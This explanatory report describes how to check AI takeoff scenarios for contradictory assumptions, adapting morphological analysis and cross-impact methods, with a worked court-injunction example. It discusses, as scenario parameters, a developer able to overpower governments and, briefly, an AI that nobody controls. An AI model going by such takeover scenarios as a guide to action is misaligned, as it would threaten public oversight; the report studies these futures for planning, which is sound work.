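# Checking AI takeoff scenarios for internally inconsistent assumptions

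## What a consistency check is and where it came from

A consistency check tests whether the assumptions in a story about the future can all be true together. Defence planners and energy researchers have run such checks for decades. The same techniques apply to stories about advanced AI, which usually combine assumptions about technology with ones about companies, governments and courts.

For example, in a short story of that kind, one AI developer builds systems so far ahead of everyone else's that it could overpower its competitors and the government of the country where it is based. A rival sues. The court orders the developer to stop using the systems until the trial, and the developer switches them off.

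Each half of the story is easy to imagine by itself, and a reader may well not notice that the story doesn't explain why the developer complies when nobody can force it to. There may be a good explanation. Perhaps its own staff would walk out if it defied a court. Someone checking the story for consistency asks whether both halves can be true together, and what further assumptions that would require.

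The checker does not assess whether any developer will get as far ahead as the scenario assumes, in what year that might happen, or whether courts should issue the orders it describes. Passing the check does not make a scenario a forecast. If the checker's stated judgements are correct, a ministry that plans around a failed scenario is preparing for something that cannot happen.

### The vocabulary

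A scenario describes one possible future through several assumptions that its writer intends to be true together. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Johansen (2018) writes that a scenario belongs in a planner's set because it could happen, whatever its probability.

A parameter is a question about the future that a scenario must answer. In the court story, one parameter is the size of the leading developer's advantage, and another is whether powerful organisations obey the courts. A parameter's possible answers are its states. For example, the advantage might be nil, a few months, or overwhelming. A configuration is a choice of one state for every parameter, and it gives the outline of a scenario without names, dates or dialogue. Some authors call parameters "descriptors" and states "values". The judge is the person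 or AI model that decides whether two states are compatible.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky introduced this definition in 2016, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and researchers checked and revised it.

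Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People call it fast or gradual depending on its length, which they measure in different ways. Sarma and colleagues compare two of these measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the calendar time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

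A scenario that combines a fast takeoff with ordinary economic growth throughout can be consistent on Bostrom's measure, since the gains might all occur inside a laboratory before anybody sells anything. It is inconsistent on Christiano's, because his fast takeoff includes a year in which output doubles. Two careful judges could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same scenario only because they define "fast takeoff" differently.

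A decisive capability gap is a lead in AI so large that its holder could overpower certain others, who need to be named. A company that could overpower its commercial rivals may still be helpless against an army, and a state with a decisive lead over its neighbours may not have one over the company that built its AI systems. The court story is awkward because its developer has a decisive lead over both its competitors and its own government.

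The rule of law means that public laws bind everyone, including the powerful, and that people obey the rulings of independent courts. A single obeyed order does not meet this definition. A developer that complies only because doing so is easy at the time, and would otherwise refuse, is not bound by the law.

### Possible, consistent, plausible, probable

People use these four words almost interchangeably when they praise or attack a scenario, and much confusion follows.

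A scenario is logically possible if the meanings of its words do not make it contradict itself. A scenario in which one developer is ahead of all others and two developers are tied for first place fails this test, whatever the facts about the world. The court story passes, because saying that a developer could overpower the government does not imply that it does.

Johansen counts a combination of assumptions as consistent only if it is free of contradiction and of assumptions that are empirically impossible or highly improbable. Johansen illustrates this with an example from the Shell planner Pierre Wack. By 1972, Shell's analysts had worked out that demand for oil was growing so much faster than supply that only ten years of low economic growth would restore the balance. Normal growth and a decade of cheap, stable oil were logically compatible, but they could not both happen given what the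 analysts knew about supply, so Shell could drop the balanced, low-price market from its scenarios.

Empirical judgements of this kind depend on what the people making them know at the time. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a disaster-planning study in Kobe that ruled out the pair "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard from occurring", and adds that earthquakes cannot be prevented *yet*. This caveat matters more for AI scenarios, because AI may change what is feasible. "Consistent" therefore always means "consistent under these judgements", and a checker who doesn't write the judgements down leaves others little to work with.

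A plausible scenario also has a believable path from the present to the future it describes. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden for the requirement that a scenario rest on cause and effect. The court story lacks such a path, which would have to explain how a developer built up such a lead while watched by a government that still had working courts and, at the start, all the power. Johansen argues that this requirement can do harm, at least in defence planning, because wars often come out of accidents, misperceptions and runaway escalation, and a planner who insists on a tidy causal chain will tend to throw out the rare disasters that matter most. That is a reason to test first whether the parts of a future can coexist, and only later how the world might get there. It seems a good reason for AI too, because a fast takeoff is the sort of break from trend that a demand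 for familiar causes would filter out.

A consistent scenario can still be improbable. Suppose a scenario makes ten independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true. The scenario is consistent, but the chance that all ten hold is about 11 percent. Adding detail lowers that chance further, although a detailed story usually feels more convincing than a bare one.

*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that techniques that leave out probability are unsuitable for risk assessment, where analysts want an estimate that may be above the true risk but never below it. A list of consistent scenarios doesn't provide such an estimate. A judge who rules out a combination as "highly improbable" may also have ruled out the accident the risk assessor was looking for. The objection is sound for anyone who needs a risk figure, but it is weaker where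 nobody could defend one.

### Where the techniques came from

The oldest of the techniques is morphological analysis, which Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at Caltech, developed in the 1940s. He wanted to correct for the fact that people who design things consider only the few combinations that occur to them. The method is to list every parameter of the problem and the states of each, then go through all the configurations.

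Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, retell Zwicky's example of the telescope, whose parameters include the recording device and the way light interacts with the optical parts. They also describe a later study in which Zwicky used six parameters to lay out 576 theoretically possible kinds of propulsion system. The analyst had to discard the impossible combinations while staying open to strange ones that nobody had thought of.

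Checking every configuration soon becomes unmanageable, since six parameters with four states each already give 4,096 configurations. The solution, which took some time to become standard, is to judge pairs of states instead of whole configurations. The same six parameters give only 240 pairs, and a single incompatible pair eliminates every configuration that contains it. Johansen reports that this step, called cross-consistency assessment, often removes more than 90 percent of the configurations.

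Meanwhile, in 1966, the forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer explored whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events might interact. A simple list of predictions ignores these interactions. Their first attempt was a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card carried an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether the event happened. If it did, instructions on the back of the card had them raise or lower the probabilities of other events.

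In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a cross-impact matrix. They scored each influence from -10 to +10, ran the game many times on a computer, and counted how often each event occurred to produce revised probabilities. Gordon notes that the matrix also reveals arithmetical contradictions that sometimes occur among experts' stated probabilities, a by-product that turned out to be at least as useful.

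Morphological analysis reached futures studies at about the same time. In 1967, Theodore Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer, used it at the Stanford Research Institute to lay out the ways non-state groups might threaten to use nuclear weapons. Russell Rhyne, who was associated with the same institute, developed Taylor's work into a general technique for writing scenarios, called field anomaly relaxation. The "anomalies" are combinations whose elements cannot coexist, and the analyst removes them in rounds until a coherent set remains.

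Álvarez and Ritchey place Rhyne's start in the late 1960s, while daemon.be's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, a web page on the method, gives 1971. Álvarez and Ritchey are openly irritated that Rhyne renamed an existing method, though Ritchey's two decades of work with the original may have influenced that reaction. But they credit Rhyne with the modern layout of the table and the practice of judging every pair. Rhyne solved the problem of applying Zwicky's method to politics and society, where an analyst cannot calculate whether two things are compatible and has to ask people who know.

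Rhyne worked by hand, which led to mistakes in listing the surviving configurations. The British engineer Ken Norris had suggested in 1963 that computers might do the elimination and make it depend less on the engineer's intuition. The Swedish Defence Research Agency began computer-aided work on scenarios in the early 1990s and produced the first dedicated software in 1995. The computer only applies the judges' verdicts, but it does so across thousands of configurations without mistakes, so a group can change a verdict and immediately see what else changes.

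Consistency checks still had a weakness, because judges who are asked only whether two states can coexist don't consider which one influences the other, or how strongly. A configuration may therefore contain no forbidden pair and still be unstable, because the influences among its states would change some of them. Cross-impact matrices did record influences, but critics objected to running elaborate calculations on rough expert opinion.

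The German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance in 2001 and published it in 2006. He wanted to keep the influences between states but drop the elaborate calculation. Judges score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each other state, and the analyst only has to add and compare the scores to find configurations in which the rest of the scenario supports every state. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the method with five people who influence one another's opinions and may each agree, disagree or be indifferent. Two of the 243 combinations are consistent, and Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. A judge who looked only at that pair would have had no reason to expect them to agree.

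Both families of technique are still in use. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, presents cross-impact balance and morphological analysis as the standard ways of selecting scenarios by consistency. The newest development is the use of a language model to simulate the expert judges. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a model plays five experts who argue about Germany's energy transition to 2050 and fill in the whole cross-impact matrix. This saves a lot of human time, but the simulated experts may all share the model's blind spots, and the paper suggests using several different models as a council.

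### Why AI scenarios need the check

Most of the AI material to which this report applies these techniques comes from four works: *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, and two sets of alternative scenarios, one from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and one from the UK government. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a single path from the AI of that time through the automation of AI research to rapid gains in capability.

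Planners use scenarios to decide what to prepare for. In defence, where the practice is oldest, Johansen describes how analysts draw up several possible armed forces, test each against a set of scenarios, and look for gaps. A NATO study found that all nine contributing nations used scenarios to work out what forces they would need. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, as contingencies to prepare for. They cite war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had. If advice depends this much on assumptions, a scenario whose assumptions contradict each other can lead to advice for a situation that could never occur. A government that tested its AI policy on the court story, for example, might conclude that injunctions are enough.

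In most fields, bad assumptions eventually show up in a poor forecasting record. Weather forecasters, for example, learn within a day whether they were right. Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI or takeoff this way because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the event happens only once and had not happened when they wrote. Skill at short-range questions about AI may not carry over to these forecasts. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts.

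Consistency is a much weaker test than a track record, but it is available now. It also still applies when forecast dates change. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. That revision matters for how probable the timetable of *AI 2027* is, but it doesn't settle whether the events in the scenario fit together.

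## Turning a scenario into a list of assumptions

Authors usually write AI scenarios as stories. To check one, a reader first has to turn it into a table of parameters and states. Mistakes at this stage can create contradictions that the author never wrote, or hide real ones.

The court story, with dates and an ending added, is short enough to work through in full. In January 2028, a company's AI first matches human professionals at nearly all work done on a computer. By September it is far better than the best of them, and the company could overpower any competitor or government, including that of its own country. A rival sues in October. In November a court orders the company to stop using the system until the trial, and the company switches it off. In 2030 the government of the same country loses an election case in the highest court, ignores the ruling, and is still in office a year later.

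### Marking the claims the plot depends on

The checker goes through the text and marks every claim that the plot needs. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's handbook on finding the weak points of plans, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". One way to recognise them is to suppose a claim is false and see how much the plot changes. If the rival sued in December instead of October, little would change. But if the company were only slightly ahead, the government could enforce the order, and nobody would wonder why the company complied. Dewar also asks how likely each assumption is to fail, which a consistency checker can leave aside.

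The hardest assumptions to find are those the author never wrote down. In Dewar's example, someone plans a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant and takes for granted that the guest likes seafood. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had got far with that work. The court story also has unwritten assumptions, such as that the company can switch its system off.

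Dewar recommends showing the list to someone who had no part in making it and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Newcomers often add something that seemed too obvious to mention. Software can help with a first pass. *Polyscene* cites work by Davis that used language processing to extract a map of factors and their influences from documents. But a tool that collects only what is on the page will miss unstated assumptions.

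Proposals contain assumptions too. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo describes *AI 2040: Plan A* as a proposal, not a prediction. The plan recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It can only work if they keep to the agreement, so their compliance goes on the list.

### From claims to parameters and states

For each marked claim, the checker identifies the question it answers and makes that question a parameter. For example, "The company could overpower any competitor or government" answers how far ahead the leading developer is. The checker then lists the other answers the author might have given.

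The states of a parameter should cover every case and overlap as little as possible. Johansen, who takes this rule from the Swedish analyst Maria Stenström, suggests fixing the two extremes first and then filling in between them. In a Norwegian study of who might threaten the country, the extremes were a state and an individual, with networks and businesses in between. The same study ended its list of means with a catch-all, "other means". A catch-all makes the list complete, but judges can say little about what "other" is compatible with, so it should hold only cases that hardly matter.

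Some answers can be true together, as when a government may use AI for both policing and tax collection. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, calls a parameter with such answers an AND-list, and one whose answers exclude each other an OR-list. An analyst can use both kinds by keeping track of which is which. The simplest way to handle an AND-list is to split it into several yes/no parameters.

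The running example has five parameters, each an OR-list. In the definitions below, the leading AI is the system that scores best on an agreed set of tests on the date in question. The leading developer is whoever controls that system, even if someone else built it, and the leading country is where most of the computers running that system are located.

| Parameter | State | Definition |
|---|---|---|
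| Takeoff speed | Fast | AI goes from matching human professionals at nearly all computer-based work to far surpassing the best of them within 12 months |
| | Gradual | The same progress takes longer than 12 months |
| Capability gap between the leading developer and all others | Decisive | The leading developer could use its AI to overpower any other developer or government |
| | Large | The gap is not decisive, but 12 months ago the leader's AI was already as good as the runner-up's is now |
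| | Narrow | The gap is not decisive, and the runner-up is less than 12 months behind |
| Holder of the leading AI | One company | A single company controls access to it |
| | One government | A single government controls access to it |
| | Several | Two or more organisations control access to it jointly |
| Rule of law in the leading country | Functions | Independent courts can rule against the government and the leading developer, and over the past 12 months both carried out every binding order within 90 days of its deadline, including costly ones |
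| | Breaks down | One of them ignored a binding order for longer than that, or independent courts can no longer rule against them |
| Obeyed international cap on frontier development | Yes | An agreement limits how capable new AI systems may be, it binds every country able to exceed the limit, and inspectors confirm that developers are keeping to it |
| | No | There is no such agreement, or inspectors cannot confirm that developers are keeping to it |

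Multiplying the numbers of states gives the number of configurations, 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72.

### Definitions an observer could check

The thresholds in this table are partly arbitrary, and another checker could reasonably choose six months where the table has twelve. But they should be precise enough that two people who knew all the facts of the scenario would fill in the table the same way.

Bostrom, Christiano and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) each classify takeoff speed differently. CFG counts a takeoff as discontinuous if a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The court story's takeoff lasts eight months, so it is fast in the running example but would probably not count as discontinuous under CFG's definition. CFG also has a parameter for a binding international agreement, which at least 20 countries or regions must establish.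 The running example also requires compliance, because an agreement that everybody ignores has no effect.

"Could overpower" is the hardest phrase in the table to check, because nobody can directly observe an unused ability. CFG's version, a decisive strategic advantage, depends on whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example through much better missile defence or by hacking military sites. That is more specific, but an observer would still have to rely on tests, exercises or expert assessment, so the checker should write down whose assessment counts.

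The checker has to decide whether a lead is decisive before measuring it in months. A three-month lead might be enough to overpower everyone else in a fast takeoff, while even a two-year lead might not be enough in a gradual one. Defining all three states in the table by months would put a decisive three-month lead under "narrow".

### How many states and parameters

Yes/no parameters are quick to judge, and CFG used only those, but they force intermediate cases to one side or the other. If the only states were "decisive" and "not decisive", leads of two years and two weeks would fall into the same state, although a court or a rival might treat the two developers very differently. A state is worth splitting if the person judging it would answer differently for its two halves.

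The states for the holder of the leading AI don't include the possibility that nobody controls it, so the running example applies only to scenarios in which people stay in control. To check a story about an escaped AI, one would add "nobody" as a fourth state, which would raise the number of configurations from 72 to 96. Adding a sixth parameter with two states instead would double the number from 72 to 144.

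The number of pairs of states to judge grows more slowly. The running example has 57, and a sixth yes/no parameter would bring that to 81. A computer can handle far more pairs, so the practical limit is how many careful judgements people are willing to make.

Dropping any parameter that is a cause or a consequence of another saves work, but it is risky in a consistency check, because a contradiction often lies between a cause and an effect that the author has left out or reversed. CFG dropped such parameters when it cut 25 candidates to nine, because it wanted each one to add variety to its scenarios, which makes sense when inventing scenarios. One of the parameters it dropped was decisive strategic advantage, as a likely consequence of superintelligence, and without that parameter the problem in the court story wouldn't appear in the table.

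A checker can safely drop a consequence that follows by definition from the other parameters, but should keep it if the scenario's author makes a separate claim about it. In a list quoted by Johansen, Stenström says that the parameters in a good set should be independent of each other and also have many connections. Parameters can meet both criteria if each measures something different while its states still affect which states of the others are possible.

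### Who, where and when

For every state, the checker records whom it concerns, where and on what date, and whether the author stated it or the checker inferred it. The court story gives this result:

| Parameter | November 2028 | End of 2031 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Fast | Fast | Stated: January to September 2028 |
| Capability gap | Decisive, company over all others | Not mentioned | Stated for 2028 |
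| Holder of the leading AI | One company | Not mentioned | Stated for 2028 |
| Rule of law in the company's home country | Functions | Breaks down | Inferred for 2028 from one obeyed order; stated for the later date |
| Obeyed international cap | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

Two claims about the courts contradict each other only if they concern the same country at the same time. Courts that work in 2028 and fail in 2030 are not a contradiction, though a reader without the dates might see one. How the country got from one state to the other is a fair question, but it concerns plausibility rather than consistency. Johansen treats each configuration as a static point, so a story that changes over time needs one column for each stage.

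The table needs a new column whenever any parameter changes state. CFG drafted its scenarios year by year, which suits slow changes, but in the court story the whole takeoff happens between January and September 2028. A table with one column for each January would show human-level AI in one column and, in the next, a company that has already switched off a far stronger system. It would leave out the months when the company was under a court order and had the power to defy it.

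Authors leave many parameters out, and the checker should not fill them in with whatever is true today. One assumption people make without noticing, according to Dewar, is that life will go on much as before. The checker should ask the author or, failing that, leave the parameter open and test every state. The November 2028 column then stands for two configurations, one with an obeyed cap and one without. The later column stands for 18, because any combination of three gaps, three holders and two answers about the cap is possible. An incomplete story fails the check only if every way of completing it fails. If only one way passes, the story depends on an assumption missing from the text, and the checker should name it. CFG avoided some of this trouble by explaining in its stories why a factor such as powerful freely downloadable models was absent.

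The same caution applies to inferences. For example, the checker should reconsider the entry for the rule of law in 2028 if the author meant only that the company found it convenient to comply that month.

### Three common faults

Vague words cause the most trouble. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* calls progress "gradual" if it levels off and produces narrower, specialised systems. In the running example, a gradual takeoff still ends with AI far beyond human ability. A checker who read CFG's "gradual" in the second sense would record a takeoff where there wasn't one. Definitions can also change within a single document. CFG first defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, and later on the same page as at least a year. Ritchey observes that poorly defined concepts become obvious once people compare them in pairs, and calls this "garbage detection". The remedy is to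 rewrite the definition and redo any judgement that relied on the old one.

Another fault is to let two parameters measure the same thing. If the table had defined "several" holders as rivals with about equally good AI, any configuration with several holders and a decisive gap would contradict itself, because equal rivals have no such gap between them. A scenario in which three governments jointly ran one overwhelmingly powerful system would then fail the check only because of that definition. Defining "several" by joint control removes the problem.

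Ritchey warns against removing all overlap, though. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, one parameter covered where to build them and another covered the aims of the policy. "Only largest cities" contradicted "all get same shelter quality". One parameter came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, and the contradiction was a real finding about Swedish policy. If a scenario's author makes two overlapping claims, both belong in the table, but it is a mistake to add an overlap that the author didn't write.

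A missing parameter can hide a conflict. Suppose the company in the court story also publishes its newest model, so that anyone can download and run it. None of the five parameters records this, so the table would stay the same. Yet CFG notes that powerful downloadable models limit how far one developer can pull ahead. The company could keep a decisive lead only through some other advantage, such as far more computing power to run the model. Adding a parameter for whether the leading model is public would show the conflict.

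Johansen concedes that nobody can be certain a set of parameters is complete. Rereading the story alongside the finished table can help catch claims that the story depends on but the table omits.

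## Testing assumptions two at a time

Once the table is finished, a judge can compare its states in pairs and eliminate the configurations that contain an incompatible pair. Ritchey's 2015 paper on cross-consistency assessment describes the procedure, with examples from projects for clients such as the Swedish rescue services.

### From parameters to pairs of states

Before checking individual pairs of states, the judge asks whether the two parameters are directly connected, meaning that at least one state of the first cannot coexist with at least one state of the second. For example, the rule of law and the international cap are not directly connected if courts can work or fail both in a country whose AI developers obey a cap and in a country without one. A judge who accepts that they can may skip all four pairs of states.

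A group could decide which parameters constrain each other before looking at any states. Ritchey recommends this only in special cases, such as when the group already knows the subject from similar studies, because people are often unsure about these connections until they have worked through the states.

Where there is a direct connection, the judge asks whether each pair of states can coexist. One question in the rescue-services study was whether a full plan for hazardous-materials accidents was compatible with giving staff only basic training. In the running example, one question is whether AI can go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them within 12 months while every developer obeys an international cap. The judge may reason about causes in either direction, but each pair gets one verdict. For example, "a decisive gap weakens the courts" and "weak courts let a decisive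 gap develop" are arguments about the same cell.

The questions need more careful wording than most people expect. Ritchey wants an impartial outsider to ask the group the questions and keep checking that they are the right ones, since participants from different backgrounds often understand the same word differently. Someone checking a published scenario alone has no such group, but an easy substitute is to have a second person judge some of the cells separately and then compare answers.

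The judge also writes down the reason for each verdict unless it is completely obvious, and does so straight away, because people soon forget or muddle their reasons. This applies to pairs that pass as well. For those, the reason is an example of how both states could hold. Clients will ask about both kinds of verdict, and Ritchey warns that an analyst who can't answer confidently is "dead meat". Four entries for the running example might look like this:

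| Pair of states | Verdict | Type of conflict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, obeyed cap | Impossible | Formal | A cap counts only if it keeps the takeoff from finishing within 12 months |
| Decisive gap, several holders | Fits | None | Three governments could run one overwhelmingly powerful system together |
| Decisive gap, rule of law functions | Strained or impossible (disputed) | Empirical | Nobody could force the leader to carry out a costly order |
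| Narrow gap, rule of law functions | Fits | None | A government could still enforce an order against a company that is a few months ahead |

### Types and grades of conflict

A formal conflict comes from the meanings of the words alone, so only redefining them could remove it. According to Ritchey, formal conflicts are usually only a small share of the conflicts in a model.

An empirical conflict is a clash with what the judges know about the world, such as the laws of nature, current technology, or limits on resources. The conflict over preventing earthquakes in the Kobe study is an example.

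A normative conflict concerns what people ought to do. The fire chiefs in the rescue-services study applied a practical norm when they pointed out that every service could have specialised equipment, but that it was bad policy to give it to services whose staff weren't trained to use it. Ethical norms came up in workshops for the education ministry of an Asian country, where students' moral values were among the things schools might assess. Working with the model, participants had to consider which purposes, if any, could justify assessing those values.

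Drawing up policy options requires normative judgments, but a check of whether a future could occur should not rule anything out on normative grounds, because people often do what they ought not to do.

Zwicky and Rhyne recorded only whether each pair was possible. With software to do the elimination, Ritchey could use three grades: the pair fits, it is possible but strained, or it is impossible. On an empirical question, the middle grade covers pairs that are unlikely or far-fetched. An analyst could add more grades, but Ritchey warns against "false resolution", meaning grades finer than the judges' knowledge can support.

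Flags are often more useful than extra grades. A judge can mark a pair as possible but too expensive, possible only with a technology that may yet emerge, or possible only if someone higher up decides on it. The technology flag would often apply in AI scenarios. Compliance with a cap, for instance, may depend on inspection methods that nobody has developed yet.

### Counting configurations and cells

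Three formulas give the size of the job. For N parameters with v₁, v₂, … , v_N states:

- The number of configurations is v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N.
- The number of pairs of parameters is N(N − 1)/2.
- The number of pairs of states, or cells, is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over all pairs of parameters.

The running example has five parameters with 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 states, which makes 72 configurations and 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs of parameters. Takeoff speed forms 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 cells with the other four parameters. The capability gap adds 9 + 6 + 6 with the remaining three, the holder of the leading AI adds 6 + 6, and the rule of law adds 4 with the cap. The total is 57 cells. Squaring the total number of states, subtracting the square of each parameter's number of states, and halving the result gives the same answer: (144 − 30)/2 = 57.

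Checking 57 cells at two minutes each takes about two hours. Nine parameters with four states each produce 576 cells, which would take about 19 hours.

An "impossible" verdict removes more configurations when the two parameters have fewer states. The number removed is the total number of configurations divided by the product of the two parameters' state counts. In the running example, a verdict on two yes/no parameters removes 72/4 = 18 configurations, and one on two three-state parameters removes 72/9 = 8. Verdicts on parameters with few states therefore deserve the most care.

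### The running example with numbers

Under the table's current definitions, a fast takeoff and an obeyed cap don't quite contradict each other, because an agreement could set its limit high enough to allow a fast takeoff. Such an agreement restrains nobody, so the checker can reasonably tighten the definition. A cap then counts only if it is in force during the takeoff and its limit is low enough, or rises slowly enough, to keep the takeoff from finishing within 12 months. This makes the pair a formal contradiction, and ruling it out removes 18 configurations and leaves 54.

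An even stricter cap that permanently banned AI far beyond human ability would also rule out a gradual takeoff, because in this table a gradual takeoff ends at the same level as a fast one. An obeyed cap would then be incompatible with both takeoff speeds, so no configuration could include one. When a state conflicts with every state of another parameter, Ritchey's software requires the analyst to add a state to the other parameter, such as "none of the above". Here the extra state would be "no takeoff".

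"Several" holders can coexist with a "decisive" gap, because the table defines "several" as joint control. Many judges would rule the pair out because they read "several" as equal rivals. The pair appears in 8 configurations, 2 of which the verdict on the cap has already removed, so ruling it out would leave 48. A written reason makes this mistake easier to catch, because anyone can compare "the rivals are equal" with the definition.

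The court story combines a decisive gap with a functioning rule of law. This pair is harder to assess, and the next section discusses it. Ruling it out would leave 45 configurations, or 42 on the mistaken reading of "several".

| Pairs ruled out, cumulatively | Left if "several" means joint control | Left if "several" means equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 72 |
| Fast takeoff with obeyed cap | 54 | 54 |
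| Several holders with decisive gap | 54 (pair allowed) | 48 |
| Decisive gap with functioning rule of law | 45 | 42 |
| Share of the original 72 | 62.5% | 58.3% |

So far, "large" and "narrow" gaps have had the same verdict in every cell. If that were still true after all 57 cells, Ritchey would merge the two values.

### How many configurations should survive

Ritchey reports that between 1 and 10 percent of configurations survive in most models. Johansen's study of threats to Norway is typical. After judging 176 pairs, the analysts had 12 of 768 configurations left, or 1.6 percent. In the running example, around 60 percent survive on either reading.

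Part of the difference is that the example rules out only two or three cells so far. But Ritchey also says that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations, because few developments that far ahead can be excluded with confidence. An AI takeoff may be only a few years away, but it is just as far outside anyone's experience. A long list of surviving combinations would then accurately reflect how little can be ruled out, though it may not be very helpful.

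Scenarios set far in the future can still leave a short list of consistent configurations, though. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) imagined the Earth a thousand years from now, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. Checking for consistency cut their table on politics, economics and society from 16 configurations to 3, and their table on technology from 360 to 11, or 3 percent.

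This was due in large part to their cut-offs. They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). In the first table they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, but in the second they kept only those that scored 3, so a single pair with "moderate" consistency eliminated a configuration. They had said that any reduction of the larger table would make the later analysis less burdensome. That is a fair reason to write up fewer scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the others can't happen. A checker who used the stricter cut-off would reject a scenario because one pair of its assumptions was only moderately consistent.

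In the same project, Haqq-Misra and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of assumptions. This saved a lot of time, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong. The researchers reviewed every assessment and made the final judgements themselves.

### Graded scales

The main alternative to Ritchey's three grades is a matrix of numerical scores. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in a survey of scenario methods for the German Development Institute, describe a common scale:

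| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong inconsistency: the two states are completely opposed |
| 2 | Weak inconsistency: they work against each other |
| 3 | Neutral, or independent of each other |
| 4 | Weak consistency: they support each other |
| 5 | Strong consistency: they support each other strongly |

The German army's Center for Transformation has used this kind of analysis to produce national security scenarios, and companies use it too. The upper half of the scale separates states that can merely coexist from states that reinforce each other, but it does not measure probability.

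The analyst then scores whole configurations. *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) mentions adding or multiplying the scores of all the pairs. Either method can rank a configuration with a flat contradiction above one without any. Each configuration in the running example contains ten pairs. Nine 5s and a single 1, which marks a flat contradiction, add up to 46, while ten 4s add up to 40. Multiplying the scores gives 1,953,125 and 1,048,576, which puts the two configurations in the same order.

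A scale that starts at 0 fixes this for multiplication, since one 0 makes the whole product 0. With the 1-to-5 scale, the analyst needs a separate rule for rejecting configurations. Kosow and Gaßner mention excluding those that are completely inconsistent or that contain too many weakly inconsistent pairs. For checking a scenario, the safe rule is to reject it if any pair scores 1.

Even if one bad pair can exclude a configuration, grading how strongly the other pairs fit can help rank the configurations that remain, though Seeve sees no point in it. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, make the better objection that a single perceived inconsistency, which may be mistaken, can rule out an interesting combination. Their method adds up the scores, keeps the configurations with the highest totals, and picks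 a small, varied set from those. They used it to develop scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

This approach suits planners who have to choose a handful of scenarios from a million combinations, but not someone checking whether a contradiction in one particular scenario is real. A single contradictory pair makes a scenario inconsistent, however well the other pairs fit.

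The numbers are also less exact than they look. Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele (2020) note in *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment Based on Pattern Recognition* that users can hardly tell a 4 from a 5. Yet adding the numbers treats that difference as equal to the one between 1 and 2, which may separate a possible scenario from an impossible one. Three grades with written reasons usually work better for checking a scenario.

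### Ruling out too much

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities among the characteristic mistakes people make when reasoning with scenarios. Judging assumptions in pairs makes it easy to do this on a large scale. In a table of nine parameters with four states each, wrongly marking one pair of states as impossible can eliminate 16,384 configurations.

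Ritchey says beginners tend to look for a conflict in every pair of parameters, and so treat indirect links as direct ones. Suppose a judge rules out a fast takeoff with a functioning rule of law, on the grounds that a fast takeoff leads to a decisive gap and a decisive gap stops the courts from working. This argument depends entirely on the gap, which already has its own verdict. The extra verdict removes six more configurations, all with a fast takeoff and a leader who is *not* decisively ahead, which the argument gives no reason to exclude. A judge can catch the mistake by fixing the third parameter and checking the pair again. If a fast takeoff can coexist with working courts when the gap is narrow, the link is indirect.

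Some data from Gräßler and colleagues suggest that people do see connections nearly everywhere. They analysed 56 matrices that student teams had filled in for a study of weather-warning services. Where both parameters had three states, the pattern the researchers classed as neutral appeared less than 1 percent of the time. The parameters may have been closely related, since they were chosen for one study, but novices who find almost no unrelated pairs are doing what Ritchey warns about.

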